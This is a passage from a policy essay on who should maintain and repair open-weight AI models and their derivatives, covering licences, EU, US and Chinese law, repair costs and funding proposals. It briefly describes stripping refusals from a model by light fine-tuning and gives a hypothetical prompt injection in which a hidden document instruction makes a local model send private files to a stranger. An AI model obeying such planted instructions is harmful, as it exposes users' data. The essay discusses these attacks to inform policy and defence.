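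The two PHP flaws and a series of other serious vulnerabilities followed later that month, and people began to call them "Black October". On 30 October Lambert still largely held his view, but he doubted that "fine" was the right word for a turbulent period in which companies would have to spend considerable money changing how they work with software. He wrote that he should have defined the word more precisely and given more credit to people in AI safety who had discussed the risk reasonably. He also noted that he was not a cybersecurity expert.

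The quiet month is weaker evidence than Lambert first suggested. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with Z.AI, so investigators may never learn which model helped with an attack. Criminals also need time to turn a new ability into a working operation. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox show that GLM-5.3 can do the technical work, but not that anyone has used it for crime.

October's events are also weak evidence for the other side. Defenders had been using Mythos and other models to look for flaws since April, so we would expect a rise in published vulnerabilities even if no criminal had used an open-weight model. To settle the dispute, researchers would need cases in which investigators recovered the attackers' tools or computers and identified the model used.

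Restricting models may only give defenders more time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model performed about as well on hacking tests as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, defenders will have roughly half a year after a new hacking ability appears in a closed model before it appears in one that anybody can download and strip of safeguards.

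Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare in June, called keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to concentrate on strengthening computer systems. The security researcher Joshua Saxe also opposes tight restrictions in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that attackers will avoid closed models, where companies can monitor and block them, and use open ones without safeguards. Restrictions would then mostly hold back defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it.

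Saxe's argument applies best to large companies that write and update their own software. Volunteer maintainers are already overloaded, and many users install fixes late or never. If defence has to make up for safeguards that people can remove, much of the extra work will fall on these maintainers and users, most of whom had no part in releasing the model.

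## What do licences and laws require, and of whom?

People who publish open-weight models rarely promise to maintain them. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences were written for software. They let people use, change and republish the files, but supply them "as is" and disclaim liability for any harm. Meta's own Llama licence also disclaims warranties. A user who finds a safety flaw therefore has no right under these licences to a repair or a reply.

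Apache 2.0 has two terms that bear on maintenance. People who republish files they have changed must mark them as changed. Anyone may also sell a warranty or support, as long as they take sole responsibility for it. A hosting company can therefore promise its customers repairs, but the promise doesn't bind OpenAI.

OpenRAIL licences combine free access to a model with a list of banned uses. BigScience, a research collaboration, used one for its language model BLOOM in 2022, and the first versions of Stable Diffusion came with another. Both require users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. They also give the licensor the right to update the model electronically, although nobody has the technical means to do that to a downloaded copy.

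This clause is hard to enforce because it doesn't define "reasonable efforts" or specify whether a model retrained from scratch is a new version or a different model. Many people kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 after version 2.0 came out, and nobody is known to have faced legal action for it. The clause may also be missing from the licences of derivative models, because their publishers must pass on the use restrictions but can otherwise set different terms.

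### Derivatives often carry a different licence

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models on Hugging Face. Among the 20 most common licences, the child's differed from the parent's in about 15% of 320,065 cases. Most changes were to looser terms. For example, when the child of a model under Google's Gemma licence had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma licence requires people to pass on its terms.

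Some of these changes are legitimate, and a wrong label doesn't cancel the original licence. But someone who downloads a derivative may never learn of the original terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Their 15% figure counts changes from one named licence to another, so it doesn't measure how often derivatives list no licence. Whether the licence is changed or missing, a developer can't rely on it to carry a maintenance duty through several generations of models.

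### Who must fix software in the EU

A law can impose duties that a licence disclaims. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network and that somebody supplies in the EU as part of a business. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that sells the product under its own name. A manufacturer must:

- check components made by others, for example by looking at their history of security updates;
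- deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter;
- keep each security update available for at least ten years;
- report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, and share any fix the manufacturer has written;
- tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix.

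Products must also install security updates automatically where practical, unless the user opts out. This directly addresses the patch gap, which advisories alone have not closed.

The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The October attacks on PHP fell between the two dates, so a company that learned of a break-in through the PHP in one of its devices had a day to report it, but the Act did not yet require the company to repair the device. Manufacturers also had little to guide them. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that no official technical standard for complying with the Act was in place in late July.

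An individual who publishes open-source software without making money from it has no duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A foundation or company that supports such software over a long period is an "open-source steward", with lighter duties. It must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, who cannot fine it. How much it must report depends on its role. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, explains that a steward must report flaws that attackers are exploiting if its engineers work on the code, but not if it only runs events and collects donations.

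The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July. It isn't legally binding, but it shows how the Commission reads the Act. According to the summary in the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), charging for software makes its publisher a manufacturer, while a donation link or separately sold support does not. On that reading, curl probably falls outside the manufacturer's duties, since anyone can download it free and customers pay only for support. Ollama's status is less clear because the program is free, but users can pay to run larger models on the company's servers. The draft guidance treats a free privacy app that sells access to extra servers as a commercial product.

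The duty to report flaws upstream could help maintainers, because a manufacturer that has written a fix must send it with the report. It could also bring them many duplicate reports, since hundreds of companies may use the same library and find the same flaw. The European Commission's draft exempts a company that has made its own copy of a component and no longer relies on the original project for updates, so that company can keep a fix to itself. If the same exemption applied to models, many fine-tuners would qualify, because they work from a copy that receives no updates.

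### Do model weights count as software?

The Act defines software as the part of an electronic system that "consists of computer code", and the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) repeats this definition. Under the draft guidance, computer code generally means source code or the instructions that a processor carries out. Weights are numbers that a program reads, not code in either sense, so a file containing only weights may fall outside the Act, though the code that loads them is covered.

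There is also a good argument for including the weights. The draft guidance treats a printer and its separately downloaded drivers as one product because the printer can't work without them. A language model can't work without its weights, so an authority could also treat the weights and the program that runs them as one product.

No official document appears to settle the question. The January 2026 version of the Commission's FAQ has no entry on AI models, and Orrick notes that the Commission may later publish guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI law.

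If weights count as software, their developers may not get the open-source exemption. The Act reserves it for software whose source code is public and whose licence lets everyone use, change and republish it freely. Developers of open-weight models often keep their training code private, and Llama's licence restricts some uses. A company that gives such a model away as part of its business could therefore have a manufacturer's duties that the publisher of an ordinary open-source program would not have.

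When a company builds a model into a commercial product, its duties as manufacturer under the Act cover the whole product, including the model. Suppose a company sells an app that runs Llama on a laptop, and a hidden instruction in a document makes the model send private files to a stranger. The company would have to deal with the flaw even if it couldn't change the weights, perhaps by limiting which files the model can open. But the Act is about cybersecurity, so it would not require the company to fix a model that flatters users or encourages them to harm themselves.

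### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider, usually the developer, must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
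- give product builders information about what the model can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

Providers of open-source models need to meet only the third and fourth of these obligations. To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a free licence and public weights, architecture and instructions for use. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that a developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use or by collecting personal data for anything beyond security. Llama probably doesn't qualify, because the largest companies need separate permission from Meta to use it.

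The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open models, but this argument is only partly convincing for maintenance. The exemption removes the duty to give product builders documentation and keep it up to date. A builder can run its own tests on public weights, but it can't learn from them what the developer tested or which flaws the developer already knows about.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable capabilities or impact. This power could matter for a model like GLM-5.3, which became better at hacking through later training on the same base. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents along with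 possible corrections. The Act doesn't specify how a provider should reduce a risk in copies it can't reach.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that a model still counts as the same model after its original developer trains it further, however much computing that takes. A developer that repairs its weights therefore doesn't take on a new set of duties, which removes one reason to avoid repairs.

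The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so R1 is still in its grace period. gpt-oss was published three days after the cut-off and has no grace period. The Commission also issued procedural rules for these powers in 2026. They allow it to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and to ask for access to it. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk uses.

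### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a fine-tuner normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the fine-tuner has to document only the changes and the new training data.

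Llama-3.1-8B shows how high this threshold is. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 7.2\times10^{23}$$

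and a third of this is $2.4\times10^{23}$.

Cao and colleagues severely weakened this model's refusals with only 1,600 everyday examples. If each example had 500 tokens, the training took about $3.8\times10^{16}$ operations, or one six-millionth of the threshold. A fine-tuner would have to train the model on about five trillion tokens to become a provider.

When a developer doesn't disclose how much computing it used, the fine-tuner uses a threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

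| | Threshold, in operations | Tokens needed to reach it with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original computing known | $2.4\times10^{23}$ | 5 trillion |
| Original computing unknown | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | 700 billion |
| The 1,600-example fine-tune | – | 0.0008 billion |

The rule spares hobbyists and small companies a lot of paperwork, as the Commission intended. But the amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. A person who deliberately removes a model's refusals also stays far below the threshold, and so has no duties as a provider.

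Other parts of the AI Act may still apply to what someone builds. A bank that uses a fine-tuned model to decide who gets a loan has duties because that use is high-risk, regardless of how much training the model received. The July amendments postponed those duties until December 2027.

### Paying for harm from a missing update

Under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer may have to pay if the lack of a fix injures somebody, though the directive doesn't order anyone to publish fixes. It expressly includes software and AI systems. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that each member state has to pass.

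Under the directive, a person can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. An "as is" clause in a licence can't block the claim. Businesses can't use the directive to recover their own losses.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. That defence fails if the product became unsafe because it lacked a necessary update that was within the manufacturer's control. The European Union also warns in the introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act that a lack of security updates could make a manufacturer liable.

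The directive's definition of control includes the ability to supply an update, and a developer can publish corrected weights even if it can't delete the old ones. A developer that knew of a dangerous flaw and did nothing might therefore be liable. It would have a much better defence if it published a fix and the user chose not to install it, since the directive treats installation by the owner as beyond the manufacturer's control.

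Responsibility for derivatives is harder to assign. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. But a change also counts as within the original manufacturer's control if that manufacturer authorised it, and an open licence authorises everyone to make changes. A claimant could therefore argue that the developer remains responsible for every derivative. Courts seem more likely to require closer involvement than a general permission, but none appears to have ruled on this yet.

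Three other gaps could protect developers of open weights:

- The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This clearly protects a hobbyist. It may not protect a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.
- The European Commission's draft guidance notes that source code alone is not a product under the directive. A developer could argue that the same is true of a bare file of weights.
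- The same draft treats every copy of a program as reaching the market when the manufacturer first offers that version. If courts apply this idea to liability, models released before the cut-off will stay under the old rules, however many people download them later.

When a company builds free software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim compensation from the company but not from the volunteers who wrote the software. With open-weight models, the company that builds the product is therefore also the easiest to claim against.

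### The United States

No federal law in the United States requires developers to maintain the open-weight models they release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with about $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

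California's law has no general exemption for open weights. Developers must publish a report when they release a covered model or a substantially modified version, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and follow it. The law does not require any developer to issue a repair. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

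An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but only the copies under their control.

Two bills introduced in Congress in September 2025 are still proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. It would cover open-weight models because it counts giving anyone access to a model outside the developer's custody as deployment. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law. A company that substantially modified a system before using it could be liable as if it were the developer, which would move some of the burden to commercial fine-tuners.

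Injured people can already sue under state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI. That case concerned a hosted service that its operator could change at any time, so it offers little guidance on a model that someone else downloaded and modified.

### China

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are unusually direct in requiring companies to repair a model's behaviour. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public and discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Some of these repairs are censorship, because illegal output includes political content that the government bans.

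The duty falls on whoever runs the service. The rules exclude organisations that develop AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. They cover DeepSeek's chatbot, but probably not the publication of R1's weights alone.

China also has rules on vulnerabilities in software and network equipment, in force since September 2021. Makers must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days, repair it promptly, and tell affected users and downstream manufacturers how to install the fix. If the flaw is in a component, they must tell its supplier immediately. In November 2021, an Alibaba engineer reported the Log4j flaw to Apache, but the company didn't promptly tell the ministry. The ministry therefore suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months.

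These vulnerability rules deal with code. A voluntary Chinese framework on AI safety, published in 2024, warns that flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it, but doesn't require anyone to rebuild those models.

### Who owes what

EU law goes furthest in dividing these duties. The table shows how it would probably apply once all the rules are in force, leaving aside the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk uses. The product builder has the firmest duties but usually can't correct the weights. Volunteers, hobbyists who fine-tune or compress models, and private users have no duties.

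| Actor | Fix security flaws | Document or assess the model | Pay for harm from a missing fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that charges for its model | Yes, if weights count as software | Yes | Yes, if it could have supplied the fix |
| Company that gives its weights away | Unclear; perhaps only a steward's duties | Copyright policy and data summary; much more if systemic risk | Unclear |
| Model hub | None for hosting files | None for hosting files | Usually none |
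| Commercial fine-tuner | Yes, if it sells a software product | Only above the one-third threshold | Yes, if it substantially changed the product |
| Hosting company | Usually none under the Cyber Resilience Act; other security laws may apply | None for running someone else's model | Possibly |
| Product builder | Yes, including flaws in components | None as a model provider | Yes |
| Open-source foundation | Security policy and some reporting | None | None for non-commercial software |
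| Volunteer maintainer | None | None | None |
| Hobbyist fine-tuner | None | None below the one-third threshold | None |
| Unpaid redistributor | None | None | None |
| Private user | None | None | None |

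## How should the work be divided and paid for?

People who want to change how current law divides the work usually appeal to one of five principles, which lead to quite different answers in the same case.

### A flaw upstream of a chatbot

Suppose a large company publishes an open-weight model. A student fine-tunes it to answer questions about medicines and shares the result. A volunteer publishes a quantised copy of the student's model, and a pharmacy chain uses that copy in a chatbot for customers. A year later, a researcher discovers that the base model often describes two common medicines as safe to take together when they are not.

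A full repair requires the developer to correct the base model, the student to repeat the fine-tuning, the volunteer to compress the new version, and the pharmacy to test and install it. Until then, the pharmacy can make the chatbot refer every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist.

Large businesses depend on volunteers in this position. Moren (2026), in *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer*, notes that many servers get their PHP updates mainly from a source with a personal name in its address. The pharmacy may also have nobody to claim against. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no provider that has promised to cover losses from harmful or inaccurate answers.

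The table shows what each principle asks of the people involved.

| Principle | Developer | Student and volunteer | Model hub | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility follows control | Correct the base model and announce it | Describe what they changed | Show where each model came from | Limit what the chatbot may answer |
| The developer answers for foreseeable changes | Correct the base model, help others rebuild, pay for harm | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
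| Whoever can prevent harm most cheaply should act | Warn people about the flaw | Pass the warning on | Pass the warning on | Block the risky questions |
| Those who profit should pay | Pay, if the model earns it money | Nothing | Pay, if hosting earns it money | Pay towards the rebuilding |
| Volunteers are exempt | As other rules require | Nothing | As other rules require | As other rules require |

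### The case for each principle

Dries Buytaert argues in *Responsibility follows control* that control shows who could still have changed the outcome. He compares AI with driving. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever makes a particular decision. For AI, he would make developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for provenance and keeping files intact, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

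This works well for the pharmacy, which decides what its chatbot may discuss, but less well for the student, who controls whether the fine-tuned model gets rebuilt but may have graduated and lost the training data. Buytaert gives fine-tuners no separate duties, and whoever controls a repair may still lack the time or money to make it.

A second view is that the developer should be responsible for changes it could have foreseen, because it chose to release the weights and can't take them back. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the full range of likely derivatives, not just the model they publish. Under their scheme, a developer would release the weights without restrictions only if the risk from uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions was also acceptable.

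In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), the legal scholar Bryan Choi compares a liability exemption for open releases to the discredited idea that charities shouldn't have to pay for the harm they cause. In Choi's view, giving a model away is generous but doesn't remove the duty to take reasonable care.

US law may currently discourage developers from keeping control of their models and publishing safety tests. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) explains that a developer that has given up control can argue that it didn't cause the harm, and that nobody could have built safeguards that users can't remove. The kind of release that is hardest to undo may therefore carry the least legal risk. A developer that publishes its safety tests also gives people evidence to use against it in court.

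In the pharmacy case the flaw began in the base model, so the developer bears some responsibility. If the student's training data had caused it, a court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen that. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how product liability can make everyone in the chain of sale liable and leave the court to decide who pays. This approach would make lawsuits longer and more expensive when many people have modified the same model. Compensation also comes after the harm, and a developer can pay it without fixing the model on the pharmacy's server.

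In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the principle that whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost should do so. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide for policymakers, includes it among the considerations for designing AI rules. Under this principle, the product builder should often be the one to act, because, as Nobel and colleagues note, adding safeguards to an application is often cheaper and more effective than retraining the model. The pharmacy, for example, could probably redirect the dangerous questions in an afternoon.

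But the pharmacy has to know about the flaw first. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while the companies that deploy them are often smaller and less technically capable. Nobel and colleagues suggest a "duty to inquire", under which users would check model cards and published flaws before relying on a model. Riskier uses would require more checking, but checking helps only if someone has published the flaw.

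The cheapest fix for each company may be expensive in total. If a thousand companies each spend $1,000 on a workaround, the total is $1 million, which could be more than the developer would spend correcting the model.

Quintin, of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that corporations should give open-source projects both money and people. The argument is about both fairness and incentives. Lawfare's *Open-Source Security* describes software vendors as free-riders, who profit from open-source projects but have little reason to contribute, since they can use the code either way. The pharmacy is in the same position. It saved the cost of a commercial model, and its competitors would benefit from any repair it paid for.

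Deciding how much each company owes is difficult. A download count doesn't show what a model earns, and the developer may be losing money on it. A public hospital using the same model makes no profit but needs safety fixes just as much. The money also has to reach someone able and willing to do the work.

The case for exempting volunteers is that they have already given their work away. After the Log4j flaw, a writer at OSnews objected that blaming open source was victim blaming, when some of the world's largest corporations had used the library and given almost nothing back. Nobel and colleagues add that individuals and small teams can't afford lawsuits. Broad liability could drive them out and leave the field to large companies.

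In *Tainted Source Code* (2025), Choi opposes a complete exemption and compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under traditional common law, a donor's charitable motive did not affect liability, though legislatures later gave donors limited protection. A similar compromise for models might free volunteers from any duty to make repairs but still hold them responsible for recklessly false statements, such as labelling a copy as repaired without checking.

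Exempting the student and the volunteer seems fair, but it leaves two of the four repair steps to people who might not do them. None of the other principles solves this problem unless somebody else pays for the work or does it.

### Proposals for sharing the work

With a fixed support period, the pharmacy would know how long it could expect repairs. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* recommends that developers and hosting services define when they will stop supporting a model. Without such a promise, an organisation can unexpectedly be left without updates it can use. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that a developer may stop releasing improved versions, or release them on stricter terms. The organisation could keep training its old copy, but it couldn't rebuild the model from scratch with changes to the original data unless the developer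 had published that data and the training method.

A support period would cost developers money and wouldn't oblige the student to rebuild anything. People would also keep using models after the end date, as they do with old versions of PHP. But if a hub displayed the base model's end date on every derivative's page, the pharmacy could at least see the date before choosing the volunteer's copy.

Partnership on AI proposes, more broadly, sharing duties along the whole supply chain. After an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, it listed 15 measures and who should carry out each one. To limit fake intimate images, for example, developers would screen their training data, fine-tuners would add filters, hosting services would moderate models made to produce them, and application developers would let users report abuse.

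The proposal is useful because it covers fine-tuners and hosts, whom many rules overlook. It also acknowledges that responsibilities can go unassigned in such a complex chain. Its own list has one such gap, since it includes continued evaluation by fine-tuners but doesn't mention rebuilding their models when someone repairs the base model. In the pharmacy case, the chatbot might still run on the old weights even if everyone followed the list.

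A model hub could warn the student and the volunteer about the medicine flaw if both had declared their parent models. It could post a notice on their models' pages and email them automatically. Tse and colleagues regard hubs and downstream companies as the main points of control after a developer releases a model.

Hub warnings would probably be the cheapest of these proposals, since one organisation could build a system that serves millions of models. The hub would still need people to check reports before passing them on, or it would send fine-tuners false alarms like those that overwhelmed curl's maintainers. Partnership on AI notes that enforcement through user accounts reaches uploaders more reliably than downloaders, so the warnings might also never reach the pharmacy.

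Partnership on AI also considers having hubs review a model's documentation before publication. This would be harder to operate because developers often upload unfinished work and revise it. It could also make the hub more like a publisher than a neutral platform. Adding a warning after someone reports a flaw largely avoids both problems.

Tiered release would limit who can get the most capable models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want release to depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers, with an independent body assigning each model to one. Models for learning would have open weights. Models for research and development would require more identification and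 monitoring as they became more capable. Nobody could download the most capable models.

These proposals are mainly about preventing misuse, but registration would also help with maintenance. A developer with a list of everyone who had downloaded a model could write to them about a repair. The list would be incomplete if people could republish the model elsewhere, as the volunteer did.

Access rules can also work together with liability, as the economist Joshua Gans models in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In his analysis, the longer defenders have an AI model to themselves, the stronger the case for holding its developer fully liable for harm. But if delaying wider access has significant drawbacks, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better.

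### What a repair fund would pay for

Companies and governments could pay into a shared fund for rebuilding widely used derivatives. Schneier on Security's *Securing Open-Source Software* argues for public funding by comparing open-source code to roads and bridges, which governments maintain before they collapse. This argument also applies to derivatives that many organisations use, but it is weaker for models that few people rely on.

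The computing power needed to rebuild a model varies enormously. The formula $C \approx 6ND$, used earlier for the EU's fine-tuning threshold, also gives rough costs. The costs in the table are based on a graphics processor that performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Job | Operations | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens | $4.8\times10^{17}$ | 20 minutes | $1 |
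| Fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens | $4.2\times10^{19}$ | 29 hours | $90 |
| Train Llama-3.1-8B from scratch | $7.2\times10^{23}$ | 500,000 hours | $1.5 million |

These figures leave out testing and failed attempts, and the largest models would cost much more. But for an ordinary derivative, labour is likely to cost more than computing. If someone needs two days to find the data, repeat the training and check the result, at $600 a day, the labour comes to $1,200. Computing adds $90, for a total of $1,290 per model, so a fund could rebuild about 775 such models for $1 million.

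That isn't many, considering that Hugging Face has almost 98,000 models with more than 100 downloads. The fund would have to choose the most widely used derivatives, or those whose failure would do the most harm. It should probably not pay to correct base models that belong to profitable companies, because those companies would have less reason to test their models properly if somebody else paid to fix their mistakes.

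### Would open-source programmes work for models?

Programmes that pay engineers to do security work on open-source software, such as Alpha-Omega, could also pay them to work on the software that loads and runs models, because it is ordinary code.

An outside engineer usually lacks an open-weight model's original training data and methods. Paid safety staff could still test a popular base model, write warnings, and build filters or adapters for it, but normally only the developer could retrain it from scratch. Most developers of popular base models are funded companies that already employ people with the right skills. These companies mainly need a reason, such as a contract or a legal duty, to keep some of those people working on old models.

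Hobbyists' derivatives are a better match for the open-source programmes, since hobbyists are unpaid and short of time. An engineer might even work faster on models than on code. Fixing 50 codebases means understanding each one, but an engineer with 50 fine-tuners' data and settings could rebuild all their models in much the same way. The testing would still differ, because a medical chatbot and a coding assistant fail in different ways.

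To make this possible, a programme could ask fine-tuners to store their data and settings with the hub and to name someone who may publish a new version if they can no longer be reached. Some could not share their data because it is private. For example, if the student had trained the model on real conversations between pharmacists and patients, sharing them could be illegal.

Funding would remain difficult, since even PHP struggles to raise money. Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) appeared four days after the emergency release in October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation now wants companies that run on PHP to pay for security. If so many companies could neglect PHP, they could easily neglect a student's fine-tuned model. A small share of what businesses pay hubs and hosting companies might be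 a steadier source, though customers could avoid the charge by downloading models elsewhere.

Some AI companies offer their own funding. Thinking Machines announced in July 2026 that it would soon launch grants for people strengthening defences against AI misuse. These grants could lead to better repair methods, but Thinking Machines did not say that they would fund the work of keeping existing derivatives up to date.

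### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

Many companies believe that openness itself will get models repaired. In July 2026, after reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models, more than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

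The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that many teams can find and fix flaws in open models, as they do in open-source software. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, which would also make repairs easier.

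Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years to develop. He thinks testing should settle such questions.

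Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that people use with open models, and Anthropic sells closed ones.

The record of open-source software supports the signatories' claim that outsiders can find many flaws, but gives less support to the claim that outsiders will fix them. Most of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing still had no known patch in November. Weights are harder to repair than code, and even when outside researchers build a promising fix, each user has to install and test it.

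Amodei's proposal might not help the pharmacy either. He wants tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and a model could pass all of them while giving bad advice about medicines. Neither he nor the signatories say who should repair a model after release, or who should pay.

### Costs, borders and research

Large companies will find any duty to maintain models easier to meet. A team that costs $500,000 a year would hardly affect Meta's budget but could bankrupt a startup. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy could protect them from competition without making anyone safer. Exempting small models helps, but AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that this creates a "regulatory cliff" at the cutoff. Duties that increased with a model's revenue and number of users would reduce the problem, though regulators would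 need reliable figures for both.

Some developers are also outside a regulator's jurisdiction. Before a government blocks a release, Buytaert wants clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, since people might still get the same model from another country. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says that even the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, including Chinese ones that many American companies use.

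For maintenance, a regulator could work through buyers instead. It can't make a foreign developer repair a model, but it could require the pharmacy to use one that somebody has promised to maintain. The maintainer could be a local supplier, just as some companies repair old versions of PHP after PHP's own maintainers have stopped. The pharmacy would then see part of the cost of using a free model in the supplier's price.

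Restricting downloads could also prevent independent researchers from finding flaws. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is because they could study open weights directly. Under the three-tier proposal, approved auditors could still access restricted models. But somebody would have to approve them, and the researcher who found the medicine flaw might have lacked the credentials or the patience to apply.

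*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a different objection to restrictions, that customers can also remove safeguards from a closed model if its provider lets them fine-tune it. That is true, but the provider can still cut off the customer and repair the model for everyone else, which the developer in the pharmacy case cannot do.
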